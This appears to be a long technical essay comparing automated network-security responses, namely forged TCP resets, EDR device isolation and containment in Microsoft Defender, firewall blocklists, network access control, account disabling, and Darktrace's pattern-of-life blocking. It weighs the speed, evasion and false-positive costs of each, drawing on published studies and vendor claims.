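The two most detailed studies of forged resets examined censorship and traffic management, but security products use the same mechanism. For *Ignoring the Great Firewall of China* (2006), Clayton, Murdoch and Watson requested pages from a web server in China using computers in Cambridge, England, and recorded the packets at both ends. An ordinary request succeeded. When they added a banned keyword, the filtering system sent three resets to each end, with sequence numbers 0, 1,460 and 4,380 bytes ahead of the starting point. The last two offsets equal one and three full-size packets, presumably to allow for data already on its way.

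The connection closed, but the resets reached the server only after it had received the request and sent two packets of its reply. A security product that recognises an attack in a web request will often also be too late to stop that request, and can only interrupt what follows.

Resets can also arrive too early. In some of the tests, they reached the server before the request that had triggered them, and the server rejected them because their sequence numbers came after bytes it hadn't yet received. The filtering system closed those connections when it detected the next packet.

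For about 20 minutes on average after a block, the system also reset new connections between the same two computers before they had carried any content. Clayton and colleagues then repeated the forbidden request with both ends set to discard resets. The whole page arrived, although the system sent 28 resets to the Cambridge computer. They concluded that this kind of blocking depends on the "acquiescence" of the computers being blocked.

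Weaver and colleagues built a detector for forged resets. It watched for signs of a lost race, such as a reset with a sequence number lower than that of data already sent, or data that kept arriving after a reset. It also watched for groups of resets with rising sequence numbers. In 2008 they ran it at four American institutions, for periods ranging from five hours at George Mason University to more than three months at their own institute in Berkeley.

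Researchers found 193 addresses at the internet provider Comcast with suspicious resets. For 174 of these, the second reset in a pair had a sequence number exactly 12,503 higher than the first. This pattern identified equipment from Sandvine, whose chief technology officer told them that the number was a bug and the intended step was much smaller. Some of the other tools they examined also had bugs. A newer reset plug-in for Snort sent three resets to each end but raised the acknowledgement number instead of the sequence number, so the extra resets didn't help if the first one's sequence number was out of date when it arrived.

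In one case, a security product appears to have blocked a legitimate message by mistake. A mail server tried repeatedly over five days to deliver a notice that a virus-infected message couldn't be delivered. Each time, a burst of ten resets cut the connection partway through. Weaver and colleagues suspected that a virus scanner had mistaken the notice for the virus, but the site didn't answer their enquiries.

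Neither study gives a success rate. Clayton and colleagues used a small number of computers, and Weaver and colleagues could detect only resets that left visible signs. A single forged reset that arrived on time with the right sequence number might look like a genuine one sent by one of the connected computers. Genuine resets are common, and ended more than 5% of connections in a week of traffic at the Berkeley institute.

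### Where resets fail

The simplest limit is that a connection may end before the product reacts. Senseon, which sells a rival, endpoint-based form of response, notes that most web pages load in under a second and that malware can fetch a program or contact its controller just as fast. The four-gigabyte upload would take longer, at least 32 seconds at a gigabit a second or 320 seconds at 100 megabits. Even so, if the product took 102 seconds to decide, as Microsoft's did at QNET, about 1.3 gigabytes would have left at the slower speed before the reset.

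Many programs also open a new connection as soon as the old one fails, and some resume a transfer where it stopped. The product then has to recognise and reset each new connection, as the Chinese system did. This is relatively easy because a new connection has carried little or no data, so its sequence numbers have barely moved. It becomes harder if the program changes its port or destination, because the product may no longer recognise the connection as the one it meant to block.

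A reset may not be worth sending if the program reconnects. In the upload example, wrongly blocking one connection cost only 50, so blocking was worthwhile above a 0.02% chance of an attack, assuming it averted half the loss. If the program reconnects and the reset averts only 5% of the loss, the threshold rises to 0.2%. The upload has only a 0.03% chance of being an attack, so the reset is not worth sending.

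Filters against forged addresses can drop the reset. With strict reverse-path checking, a router drops a packet if it arrives from a direction the router wouldn't use to reach the packet's source address. A reset sent to the accounts computer has an outside server's address as its source but comes from a sensor inside the company, so the router would drop it. The check doesn't apply if the sensor and the computer are on the same network segment, because the reset doesn't have to cross a router. Internet providers use similar filters, which Senseon says makes resets unreliable for people working away from the office.

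ExtraHop, another network detection vendor, warns in *TCP Resets (RST)* (2021) that a reset may close the wrong connection when malicious traffic goes through a proxy, which makes connections on behalf of other computers.

Resets do nothing to traffic that doesn't use TCP. Most lookups of internet names use UDP, a simpler protocol with no connection for a reset to close. So does QUIC, which carries HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's protocol. QUIC manages its own connections, and TCP resets don't close them. An intruder who moves data over UDP therefore avoids this kind of block, perhaps without intending to.

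Finally, an attacker can make a computer ignore resets, as the Cambridge experiment did. Both ends had to ignore them in the experiment, because either end can close the connection. An attacker usually controls the outside server but doesn't always have enough control over the company's computer to change how it handles network traffic. When the attacker does, resets may fail completely.

### Vendors disagree about resets

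Vectra, which doesn't offer resets, argues in *TCP reset does not stop modern attacks* that they are hard to deliver, easy to evade and dangerous to legitimate services. Bilen (2025) makes the same case in a post of the same title on the company's blog and recommends Vectra's own response product, which works through firewalls, endpoint software and account controls. The security company Lumu takes the same position in *The Limitations of TCP Reset (RST) as a Response Mechanism*, but its arguments follow Vectra's so closely, down to the same two stories of outages, that they add little independent support.

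Stellar Cyber, which sells resets as a feature of its network detection product, presents them in *Stopping Threats in Their Tracks* as a light, immediate way to interrupt data theft, control channels and password guessing without isolating a whole computer. The argument is strongest for equipment that can't run endpoint software, such as industrial controllers. Senseon, despite its criticisms of resets, also considers them useful for such devices. In Stellar Cyber's article, the technology chief of Future Technologies reports that resets interrupted data theft and control channels in places without endpoint protection. He doesn't say how many attempts they interrupted or how many got through.

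Both vendors have a product to sell, but their technical claims can be checked against how TCP works. Vectra is right that attackers can ignore resets, reconnect, or use UDP, and that sequence numbers are hard to match on fast connections. But it doesn't mention that the server sends little data back during an upload, so a reset forged as coming from the server largely avoids the matching problem. Vectra also cites the stricter check on resets in RFC 5961, but that check does little against a reset with exactly the right number, which is easier to forge in this quieter direction.

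Forged resets work on most encrypted traffic, contrary to Vectra's claim that encryption prevents them. TLS, which protects ordinary web connections, and SSH, which administrators use to control computers remotely, encrypt the data inside a TCP connection but leave the TCP header readable. A sensor can still read the addresses, ports and sequence numbers. The operating system handles the reset at the TCP level, below TLS and SSH, so it closes the connection without the session verification that Vectra says those protocols perform first.

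The claim holds for some tunnels. Ramaiah and colleagues say that only IPsec, which protects packets below the level of TCP, can fully protect a TCP connection from forged packets. One form of IPsec encrypts the TCP header, and another leaves it readable but lets the receiver detect a forgery. If a tunnel runs over TCP, as an SSH tunnel does, the sensor can't reset an individual connection inside it, but it can reset the outer connection, which interrupts everything in the tunnel until the software reconnects.

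Vectra's complaint about extra load is weak. A reset without data is about 40 bytes, so sending two for each of 1,000 connections adds 80,000 bytes, less than a gigabit link carries in a millisecond. Even sending several to each end shouldn't noticeably slow the network. The danger to legitimate services is more serious. Vectra blames resets for bringing down a customer's data centre, though its evidence is anecdotal.

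Stellar Cyber overstates what resets can do, too. It says a reset can cut off a theft "mid-stream" and stop the transfer before any data leaves the network, but a transfer already under way has sent some data. It also says that when the product detects a malicious request to a web server, a reset prevents the request from being delivered. If the sensor receives only copies of the traffic, the request may well have arrived by then, as it did in the Cambridge experiment.

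ExtraHop summarizes the trade-off fairly by ranking resets as the easiest of four blocking methods to set up but the least effective, behind router rules, firewalls and intrusion prevention systems. Neither Vectra nor Stellar Cyber publishes figures showing how much less effective resets are. A useful test would measure how much data gets through after the product initiates a block, with separate results for uploads, downloads and short connections.

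### When Darktrace uses resets

Darktrace's product page lists several network actions that the product can take without other equipment. One blocks a particular connection and all future connections that match it, such as every outbound connection to the port used for file transfers. The page does not explain how Darktrace enforces these blocks. It lists actions through firewalls and endpoint software separately, as integrations.

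Darktrace says its link with Cisco firewalls lets customers block activity in more parts of the network, "including UDP connections". This suggests that the product's own blocks don't cover UDP, which would make sense if they rely on TCP resets.

On a forum for Wireshark, a program for examining network traffic, the user mpalinka (2022) asked about resets that seemed to come from a Linux server and carried the label "dt_antg". The user later traced them to Darktrace Antigena, which had forged them.

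Darktrace therefore very probably uses forged resets to block at least some TCP traffic on its own, although neither of its two descriptions confirms this. If it has no other way to block traffic on its own, it couldn't stop the accounts computer from uploading the same files over QUIC. The customer would then have to connect Darktrace to a firewall or to software on the computer to stop the upload.

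## Isolating a device, an address or an account

Software on the accounts computer could stop the upload over any protocol, because it can drop packets before they leave the machine. A security product can also order other machines to refuse the computer's traffic, or have the login service disable the account behind it. Microsoft's automatic attack disruption has actions of all these kinds, but only one would reliably stop the upload:

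| Microsoft's action | What enforces it | Would it stop the upload? |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate device | The security agent on the accounts computer | Yes |
| Contain device, Contain IP | The agents on the company's other computers | No, unless the upload passes through one of them |
| Contain user | The agents on all the company's computers | Only if the intruder is running it from a remote-desktop session |
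| Disable user | The login service | Not necessarily, if the program is already running |

### Isolation by the agent on the device

An EDR product isolates a computer by sending a command to its agent, the software it runs on that computer. The agent blocks all traffic except its own connection to the security service. Analysts use that connection to investigate the computer and, later, to release it from isolation.

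Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device* describes how device isolation works in Defender for Endpoint on Windows, macOS and Linux. Only Windows users get a notice explaining the lost connection, so macOS and Linux users may well report it to the help desk as an ordinary network fault.

Isolation cuts a computer off from the network but doesn't stop the programs running on it. Ransomware that already has everything it needs can go on encrypting the local disk. At QNET, the malicious program still had to download its next stage, so losing the network stopped the attack.

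Customers can choose between full isolation, which lets through only the agent's traffic, and selective isolation, which also lets through any traffic they have listed. Microsoft's *Isolation exclusions* explains that a rule can name a program, a service, a remote address and a direction, and that a blank condition matches anything. A rule that names a program but no address therefore lets that program contact any address on the internet. If an intruder were using that program to upload data, the upload would continue. A corrected rule doesn't take effect on a device already in isolation until an analyst releases the device and isolates it again.

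Isolating a server that runs Hyper-V, Microsoft's software for hosting virtual machines, also cuts off every virtual machine on it. On Linux, Defender isolates a device with the system's own packet filter, and Microsoft warns that the device leaves isolation if an administrator adds or changes a filter rule. An intruder with administrator rights could presumably end isolation deliberately in the same way.

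### Offline laptops and full VPN tunnels

An isolation order has to reach the device to take effect. If the device is offline, Microsoft retries for up to three days. A device that reconnects after that would have no restrictions, and an administrator would have to issue the order again.

A remote worker's laptop can receive an isolation order and then be unable to receive the release. This can happen with a full-tunnel VPN, which sends all of the laptop's traffic through an encrypted connection to the company's network. Isolation permits only certain programs and destinations, so the agent can no longer reach the Defender service through the tunnel, and analysts lose access to the laptop. Microsoft recommends a split-tunnel VPN, which lets Defender's traffic go straight to the internet. It also warns that devices on networks with web proxies may be unable to recover from full isolation,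 and advises selective isolation there.

Normally an analyst releases a device by clicking a button. Attic Security notes in its instructions for Defender users that manual isolation never expires on its own and that a release order for an offline device stays pending until the device next checks in. If an isolated Windows device has stopped responding, an administrator can download a script that forces the release. The script works only on that device and expires after three days, and someone has to transfer it to the device without using the network.

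The console can also be wrong about which devices are isolated. In *Isolation Issue Not IN Sync*, a post on Cisco's support forum, a customer reports that the dashboard showed the wrong state for devices entering or leaving automatic isolation. The customer's policy capped automatic isolation at 10 devices. Without the cap, the post says, staff would have had to release several hundred by hand, but the customer recognised that an attack on more than 10 machines would exceed it. This is one customer's account, but Axelsson's arithmetic shows why this kind of limit on the number of actions is needed.

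### Automatic isolation since May 2026

Microsoft added isolation to automatic attack disruption as a preview in May 2026. Before that, attack disruption could contain a device through its neighbours, but an analyst had to order isolation on the device itself. Microsoft says in its announcement that containing the user's account stops many attacks, but malicious code already running on a computer can keep communicating without that account. If only the device is isolated, the intruder can still use the stolen account from somewhere else. Microsoft therefore intends the two actions to work together.

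The preview covers only workstations that run the Defender for Endpoint agent and report to the customer's Defender service. ThreatDown, another endpoint security vendor, turns automatic isolation on by default for new customers but isolates a computer only for activity it rates as critical.

Microsoft's automatic isolation also lifts after a defined window unless an operator ends it sooner, according to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*. This protects a user whose computer the product isolates by mistake when nobody is on duty. But if the detection was right and nobody investigates in time, the intruder's program gets its connection back. Microsoft's announcement doesn't give the length of the window or specify whether the agent keeps the time itself. The second detail would matter for a laptop behind a full VPN tunnel that has lost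 contact with the service.

The automatic action uses the same isolation command an analyst would use, so the three-day retry and the VPN problem presumably apply to it too. Customers' exclusion rules do apply. trackr.live's *Defender’s Auto-Isolate Preview* quotes Microsoft's instructions as saying that attack disruption uses selective isolation by default once a customer has defined such rules. A broad exception that an administrator wrote for occasional manual use will therefore weaken every automatic isolation.

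### Containment by neighbouring machines

A company can't isolate a device this way if the device has no agent, as with a visitor's laptop or an old machine that nobody recorded. It can instead use Contain device, which makes the Defender agents on its other computers block traffic to and from the suspect device. The intruder then can't use that device to attack them.

Containment protects only computers that run the agent. Microsoft supports this blocking on computers running Windows 10 and on Windows Server 2019 or later, so a Linux server would still accept connections from the suspect computer. The suspect computer can also still reach the internet, so containing the accounts computer wouldn't stop its upload. According to trackr.live, containment is useless for a compromised laptop in a coffee shop with no managed computers nearby, but isolation works there.

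A containment can take up to five minutes to reach the other computers. If the suspect device changes its address, those computers block the new address and unblock the old one, but this can take another five minutes. Microsoft advises containing no more than 100 devices at a time, because blocking more may slow those computers down.

Contain IP works the same way on an IP address alone. Attack disruption uses it automatically when malicious activity comes from the address of an undiscovered device or one without an agent. *Automatic attack disruption* (AvivSharon, 2025) presents it as protection against "shadow IT", the equipment that staff connect without telling the IT department.

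Many computers may share one address, though. Suppose a branch office has 40 computers behind a router that replaces their addresses with its own. A file server at headquarters can't tell an infected laptop from the other 39 computers by address, so if it blocks the address, it cuts off all 40. Proxies and VPN gateways can cause the same problem.

When an analyst contains a device that shares its address with another, Microsoft's console displays a warning and a link to a search for the other devices using that address. It also displays a warning before an analyst contains a network device such as a router, since other machines may depend on it for their connections. These warnings don't help with automatic containment, which doesn't wait for an analyst to read them.

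The "contain user" action applies the same idea to an account. The company's computers refuse network logins from the account, along with the file-sharing, remote-desktop and remote-command traffic that intruders use to move between machines. They also end the account's open remote sessions. The account stays active in the login service, so both the user and the intruder may still be able to read email.

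Microsoft describes a ransomware case in which containing accounts worked. About half an hour after the activity began, the attackers used a compromised account on a device without a Defender agent to try to encrypt files over the network. Defender had already contained the account, so the computers with agents rejected the attempts. Later that day the attackers tried again with other stolen accounts, and Defender contained those too. Containing an account does little lasting good if the intruder has others and the product doesn't recognise each new one in time.

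A user containment expires within five days. Reversing it sooner requires the Global Administrator role, which Microsoft advises customers to reserve for emergencies, so a user contained by mistake at night may have to wait for one of the few people who hold that role. Enforcing the containment on a domain controller, a server that checks logins for a Windows network, also changes a central policy that all the domain controllers must then synchronise. Microsoft warns that this may set off alerts in other monitoring tools, and reversing the containment makes the domain controllers synchronise again.

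### Blocklists at the firewall

A product can block the accounts computer by sending a direct instruction to a firewall. Vectra's *Traffic Lockdown* describes a less direct method, in which Vectra publishes a plain-text list of addresses that the customer's firewalls download at regular intervals.

An address can take up to five minutes to appear on the list, and firewalls typically download the list every 5 to 60 minutes. The block can therefore start as late as 10 minutes after the decision with a 5-minute download interval, or 65 minutes with a 60-minute interval. The four-gigabyte upload could finish before then, since it takes just over five minutes even at 100 megabits a second.

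Even a prompt update may not stop a transfer already under way. By default, Fortinet's firewalls apply a new entry only to new connections and let existing ones continue until they end. Customers can turn on a setting that rechecks existing connections, but the check runs only at the list's refresh interval or every 30 minutes, whichever is shorter. A product could reasonably use both methods, since a forged reset would probably work better against this upload and the blocklist would work better against a program that keeps reconnecting.

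Polling can be faster than this. Cisco's *Create a generic text connector* describes a tool that collects address lists every 30 seconds by default and can collect them every second, although Cisco warns that very short intervals generate a lot of traffic. Polling Vectra's list faster would not remove the delay of up to five minutes before an address appears on it.

The customer needs firewalls that accept outside lists and a rule that uses this list. On Palo Alto Networks firewalls, the list stays empty until a policy refers to it. The list holds only IPv4 addresses, so a computer that also has an IPv6 address may still be able to communicate over IPv6. A firewall can block only traffic that passes through it, so a rule at the edge of the network stops an upload to an outside server but not an attack on another computer inside the network.

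A blocklist can also fail because it is too long. Blumira, which supplies its own lists to customers' firewalls, reports that some SonicWall models can't download lists of 5,000 or more entries.

Automatic entries on Vectra's list expire after 1 to 24 hours, as set by the customer, and an analyst can remove one earlier. The firewall keeps using its old copy of the list until the next download, so a mistaken block can stay in force for up to an hour after the analyst removes it. Blumira's entries can be set to never expire. A permanent entry is risky on an office network that reuses addresses, because the blocked address may belong to someone else's computer a month later.

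Vectra acts automatically only when a device reaches both a minimum urgency score and a minimum level of importance. The importance threshold can exempt unimportant machines from automatic blocking, but not important ones. This makes sense if importance mainly reflects how much damage an attack would do. If it also reflects how many people depend on the machine, the threshold limits automatic blocking to the machines where a mistaken block would do the most harm.

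### Network access control at the switch

Network access control (NAC) determines which part of a network a device may join. When a device connects, a policy server checks it and tells the switch or wireless access point which segment to put it in. If a security product later reports the device as suspicious, the policy server can have the switch move it to a restricted segment, where it might be able to reach only a repair server.

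Network access control (NAC) needs no agent on the suspect device, so it suits printers, cameras and industrial equipment. It also acts where the device joins the network, so it can stop both uploads from the device and attacks on neighbouring machines. But the customer must already have compatible switches, a policy server and a restricted segment. Vectra can send orders to NAC systems through an add-on framework, which runs on a separate machine that the customer supplies and that must be working when the order is sent.

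Devices in the restricted segment may be able to reach each other, so one infected machine could attack another unless the switch keeps them apart. A device with a fixed address may lose even the connections the segment permits, because its address belongs to the old segment. Several devices can share one switch port, for instance when a computer connects through a desk phone, and some switch settings would move them all. To undo the action, the policy server restores the device's old classification and the device reconnects, usually with a new address.

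### Disabling the account

An intruder with a stolen password can log in from any computer, so blocking one device or address may achieve little. Disabling the account prevents new logins to every system that uses the same login service.

How Microsoft disables an account depends on where the account is stored. For an account in Active Directory, which runs on a company's own domain controllers, Microsoft sends the order through a sensor on a domain controller. If the company also copies the account to Entra ID, Microsoft's cloud login service, attack disruption disables it there as well. For an account that exists only in Entra ID, an application that Microsoft manages makes the change. Microsoft is also previewing support for accounts in Okta, another login service, and Amazon's cloud.

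The customer's own software can accidentally undo the action. Microsoft gives the example of an automated job that regularly checks that every current employee has an active account. The job would turn the disabled account back on because its owner still works there, possibly while the attack is still going on.

Disabling an account doesn't necessarily end its active sessions. A service that has already checked the login may not check again for some time, and a program already running on the user's computer may not need the account at all. Trend Micro's product signs the user out of all active sessions as it disables the account, though this can take a few minutes. The action doesn't work on accounts with the Entra ID administrator role, which are among the most valuable to an intruder.

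Disabling an account is the broadest of these actions for the user because it locks them out of every machine, whereas someone whose laptop is isolated can borrow another. The effect can be wider still if the account belongs to a program. Companies often give backup or payroll software its own account, and disabling that account can stop the software on every server where it runs.

Re-enabling the account is simple. According to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*, an analyst can do it from the incident page or from the Action center, which records everything Defender has done. This restores access but doesn't rerun the backup or payroll job that failed in the meantime.

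### Servers that everyone depends on

A domain controller is one of the most valuable machines an intruder can take over, and also one of the worst to isolate. If the company has only one, people can't log in to shared files or business applications while it is offline. If it is also the only DNS server, which turns names into addresses, computers can't find services that are still running. If it is the only DHCP server, which assigns addresses, computers gradually drop off the network as their addresses expire. These outages do far more damage than an attacker who has only begun to explore the network would have done.

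Isolating a domain controller could also hinder the defence. Defender disables Active Directory accounts through its sensors on domain controllers, and an isolated controller couldn't pass the change on to the others.

AvivSharon describes a more selective form of containment, which Microsoft introduced in April 2025. Defender identifies a server's role and blocks only the ports and directions of traffic specified in a policy for that role. Microsoft says the feature supports domain controllers, DNS servers and DHCP servers. Direction matters because a domain controller has to accept login requests from other computers but seldom needs to open a remote-desktop session on an employee's laptop. Blocking only the outgoing sessions would hamper an intruder who was using the server to reach other machines, while still letting employees log in.

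The cost rule shows why selective blocking can be worthwhile. In the earlier example, fully isolating the core server was never worthwhile because the threshold was 160%. If selective blocking costs only 20,000 in disruption instead of 400,000, and averts 200,000 of the loss instead of 250,000, the threshold falls to 10%, which a good detector can reach.

Selective blocking leaves the intruder on the server with every permitted channel still open. For example, computers routinely fetch their settings from domain controllers, so an intruder who controls a domain controller can spread harmful settings without opening an unusual connection. To counter this, Microsoft is previewing a separate measure that temporarily blocks new central policies on devices it considers to be at high risk.

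In a preview that also dates from May 2026, Microsoft lets customers choose which remote actions Defender will accept on a critical server. They make the choice when they install Defender, and nobody can change it afterwards. If a company rules out isolation, an intruder who has stolen a security administrator's account can't use Defender to take a domain controller offline, but the company can't simply turn isolation on during an attack either.

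## Holding a device to its normal behaviour

Microsoft's selective blocking on domain controllers relies on a policy for each type of server. Nobody could write such a policy for every laptop, printer and camera in a company, but a product that has learned how each device normally behaves could block whatever the device doesn't usually do and let everything else through. The user of the accounts computer could go on reading email while the product stopped the unfamiliar upload. Darktrace calls this enforcing the pattern of life. By 2003, researchers had tested two simpler versions of the idea, one on programs and the other on network connections.

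### Slowing down unusual programs

In *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays* (2000), Somayaji and Forrest accepted that anomaly detectors would always produce some false positives, and looked for a response mild enough that they would do little harm.

Their software, pH, ran inside the Linux operating system and monitored system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file. For each program, pH recorded which calls normally came shortly before each call. If a program's "open" call had always come directly after "brk" or "close" and then came after something else, pH counted that "open" call as anomalous.

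pH then delayed the program's calls. At the setting used in the tests, each call waited for

**0.04 × 2ⁿ seconds**

where n is the number of anomalous calls among the last 128. When n was zero, there was no delay. One anomalous call causes a delay of 0.08 seconds, which few users would notice. With four, each call takes an extra 0.64 seconds, and with 18 it takes almost three hours, so the program has effectively stopped.

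Somayaji and Forrest tested pH against three attacks that give an intruder full control of a computer. Two targeted a remote-login program, one through a hidden password and the other through a memory error. pH's delays slowed both intruders but didn't keep them out. pH stopped both attacks when it also refused to let the suspicious program start another program. The third attack used the mail program Sendmail. Refusal had no effect on it, but delays of at least two hours stopped it.

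The researchers also ran pH on their own computers, where some false positives were seriously disruptive. When pH delayed the program that controls the screen, it could freeze the user's session. That program makes many similar calls in a short time, so pH treated its record of the program's normal behaviour as complete too early. Large programs such as the Netscape browser never settled into a stable pattern, so pH never delayed them.

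### The virus throttle

Williamson's *Throttling Viruses* (2002) applied a similar idea to network connections. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine, so an infected computer tries to contact as many different machines as it can, as fast as it can. An uninfected computer opens connections more slowly and often returns to machines it has used recently.

*Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) describes a version that ran on the computer and kept a list of up to five recent destinations. Connections to a listed address went straight through. If the list had a free place, the throttle added a new address and let the connection through. Otherwise the connection joined a queue. The throttle released one address from the queue each second, and that address replaced the oldest one on the list. If the queue reached 100, the throttle refused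 all further connections.

Suppose the accounts computer has recently used a mail server, a file server and two websites, which leaves one free place. A worm then starts trying 20 new addresses a second:

| Time since the worm started | New attempts | Let through | Waiting in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 20 | 2 (one into the free place, one from the queue) | 18 |
| 2 seconds | 20 | 1 | 37 |
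| 3 seconds | 20 | 1 | 56 |
| 4 seconds | 20 | 1 | 75 |
| 5 seconds | 20 | 1 | 94 |
| 5.3 seconds | 6 | 0 | 100, so all new connections stop |

The worm has made 106 attempts and reached six machines. In the laboratory, a test worm running at this speed got five connections through before the throttle stopped it after 5.44 seconds. Nimda, a real and much faster worm, got one through in a quarter of a second. Some of the measured times are shorter than the stated speeds allow. For instance, a test worm making 200 attempts a second should need half a second to make 100, but the throttle stopped it in 0.02 seconds, presumably because the attempts came in bursts.

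The throttle restricts an infected computer to protect the others, so it works best when most computers have it. On a test network of 16 machines without throttles, Nimda infected all of them in just over 20 minutes. With throttles on three-quarters of the machines, it infected about half in the same time and still hadn't reached all 16 after 70 minutes. When every machine had a throttle, Nimda couldn't spread.

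The throttle seemed to have little effect on legitimate users. Twycross and Williamson received no complaints from colleagues who tried it, and when they simulated it on traffic from their company's network, it never classified legitimate activity as a worm. They describe these results as preliminary and don't give the number of users or connections.

Once the queue fills, the throttle blocks all new connections, which in the example happens after 5.3 seconds. Even before then, the worm's targets push older addresses off the list, so a new connection to the mail server may have to wait in the queue. The throttle also does too little to stop a slower intruder. If the accounts computer tried 38 new machines at once, one connection would go through immediately and the other 37 over the next 37 seconds. This calculation ignores automatic retries, which the throttle counted as separate attempts.

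### Darktrace's actions in order of severity

Darktrace compares activity with a much fuller record than five recent addresses, and its product blocks connections where the throttle would delay them. Darktrace lists these actions for network activity, here arranged from mildest to most severe:

| Action | What the device can still do |
|---|---|
| Block matching connections | Everything except connections that fit the same description, such as those to one port |
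| Enforce the group's pattern of life | Anything that it or similar devices normally do |
| Enforce the device's own pattern of life | Anything that it normally does itself |
| Block all outgoing or all incoming traffic | Communicate in the other direction |
| Quarantine | Nothing, apart from any exceptions the customer has set |

Holding a device to its group's pattern is milder than holding it to its own, because the group's pattern permits more. If the accounts computer has never used the payroll server but similar computers often do, it can connect under the group's pattern but not under its own. Darktrace's software forms these peer groups automatically.

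In its 2018 white paper, Darktrace lists TCP resets among the ways its product interrupts connections. Without help from other equipment, the product probably enforces a device's pattern of life by resetting each abnormal TCP connection as it opens.

### How the product chooses and escalates

On Darktrace's "Automatic" setting, the product chooses an action based on details in the alert. For example, if the alert concerns suspicious file sharing over port 445, the Windows file-sharing port, the product may block only connections to that port.

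According to the white paper, the product first blocks a single abnormal connection, such as malware contacting its controller, once a device's threat score passes a minimum. If the malware switches to another channel, the product takes the earlier event into account and enforces the group's pattern of life. If the activity continues, it enforces the device's own pattern. Darktrace doesn't give the minimum score or explain how much each event adds to a device's score, so outsiders can't check whether a given response was proportionate.

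The actions are temporary. Darktrace's *Antigena Endpoint*, a data sheet for the version that runs on computers, describes blocking connections or enforcing the pattern of life "for a given length of time".

Darktrace's *Detecting Insider Threats Without Rules* (2017) describes a block at a manufacturing company, where a device opened two remote-desktop connections to an outside server that no other device there had contacted. The company's firewall blocked remote desktop only on its usual port, and these connections used another. Darktrace's product blocked all outgoing traffic from the device for 10 minutes. The device turned out to be an employee's personal one, and the server was associated with a competitor. According to Darktrace, the employee was trying to send out valuable intellectual property, though the connections carried only 0.19 megabytes out of the company and 3.77 megabytes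 in.

The device had first appeared on the network that day, so the product had almost no record of normal behaviour to hold it to. The product might cut off a new employee's laptop just as bluntly if the laptop triggered a false positive on its first morning. A ten-minute block at two in the morning would also only delay the accounts computer's upload, unless the product blocked the upload again when it resumed.

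*Containing Cyber Threats with Autonomous Response* (Heinemeyer, 2019) follows the escalation through a five-day ransomware attack. The product was in human confirmation mode and kept proposing actions, but the security team didn't respond in time and the attack ran to completion.

The attack began when a computer downloaded a program from an unfamiliar server. The product proposed blocking that server's address and port, and when the computer contacted the server again, it proposed blocking all outgoing traffic. The computer then made more than 160,000 failed attempts to connect to other machines in the company and was inactive for four days. It then used PsExec, a remote administration tool, to send files to 38 machines, and compromised 28 of them. The product proposed enforcing the computer's pattern of life at 08:03 and blocking all its outgoing traffic at 08:43. Eventually, at least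 40 devices were encrypting files. Heinemeyer says the product would have quarantined them in autonomous mode.

The product had proposed blocking all outgoing traffic before the quiet period, but when the attack resumed, it began with the milder step of holding the device to its pattern of life. This makes sense if its proposals depend mainly on recent activity, but an intruder could then get a milder response by staying quiet for a few days.

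Heinemeyer argues that autonomous mode would have ended the attack at the first download. That is plausible, but the intruder could have tried another server. The 40 minutes between the last two proposals don't show how quickly the product would have escalated in autonomous mode, because nothing hindered the attack during that time.

The product may also propose several actions for one device. Darktrace's *Hola VPN abuse* describes another case in human confirmation mode, where the product would have blocked specific ports and addresses, blocked all outgoing connections, and enforced the device's pattern of life.

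### Which connections survive each action

Suppose the accounts computer normally uses a mail server, a file server and two websites, and one morning it begins contacting 38 other machines in the company. It connects to them through port 445, which it also uses for the file server. Two of the 38 are payroll servers that similar computers use every week. If "outgoing" means connections that the accounts computer opens and "incoming" means those that other machines open to it, the actions would have these effects:

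| Action | Mail server and websites | File server | The 38 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block outgoing connections to port 445 | Available | Blocked | All blocked |
| Enforce the group's pattern | Available | Available | 36 blocked, 2 payroll servers available |
| Enforce the computer's own pattern | Available | Available | All blocked |
| Block all outgoing traffic | Blocked | Blocked | All blocked |
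| Block all incoming traffic | Available | Available | All available |
| Quarantine | Blocked | Blocked | All blocked |

Holding the computer to its normal behaviour works best here because it blocks its connections to all 38 machines without taking away anything the user normally needs. Blocking port 445 cuts off the file server, which might stop most of the user's work, although this is supposedly the milder action. The product could keep the file server available by blocking the 38 addresses individually, but it might have to wait for the computer to contact each one first.

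Enforcing the group's pattern is less disruptive for a user who needs the payroll servers for the first time, but it is less safe, because an intruder may want those two servers more than the other 36. Blocking incoming traffic does nothing against this attack, although it would help if the 38 machines were attacking the accounts computer.

The table covers only where each connection goes. Ransomware on the accounts computer could still encrypt the company's documents on the file server, since that is a normal destination. To prevent this, the product has to detect that the computer is using the server abnormally. Darktrace's white paper describes such a case at a financial services company, where the product interrupted attempts to write encrypted files to shared folders seconds after they began.

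### When legitimate work is new

In a product brief for Antigena, Darktrace supports its promise of no disruption with an example from a Japanese consultancy, where intruders had broken into the security camera system and were moving large amounts of data. The product blocked the transfer to an outside server while the cameras kept working. This is close to the most favourable case possible, since cameras do the same few things every day and the product could clearly distinguish that normal activity from the theft.

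Office work changes more. Suppose the IT department moves the company's files to a new server over a weekend. On Monday, every computer starts sending large amounts of data to a machine it has never used. If the product mistakes this for an attack and enforces each computer's pattern of life, it blocks connections to the new server and permits connections to the old one, which no longer has the files. A new supplier's website or a tax program that runs once a year could cause the same trouble for one employee.

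The promise that normal work continues is least reliable when the alarm is false, because the unusual activity the product blocks is then legitimate work. When the alarm is correct, that activity is the attack, and blocking it may not disrupt the user's work at all.

Even when an alarm is correct, holding a device to its normal behaviour can block new work unrelated to the attack. Suppose an employee needs an average of one unfamiliar connection per eight-hour day, at random times. The chance of needing one during a ten-minute block is about 2%, but during an eight-hour block it is about 63%. Someone who browses the web will need new connections far more often.

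Darktrace's *Unusual but benign* warns of this problem in email, where accepting messages only from known senders also blocks "unusual but legitimate, and potentially important" ones. It proposes judging each message in a wider context, which can prevent a false alarm. But once the product is enforcing a device's pattern of life, it restricts network connections in much the same way as the email rule Darktrace criticises.

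Enforcing the peer group's pattern lets an employee reach the new supplier's website if similar computers already use it regularly. It doesn't help on the Monday after the file server moves, because no computer has used the new server before. Continuous learning should eventually make the new server normal, though Darktrace doesn't specify how long this takes. Until then, the company has to rely on blocks being narrow and short, or on somebody lifting them.

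### When an attack looks normal

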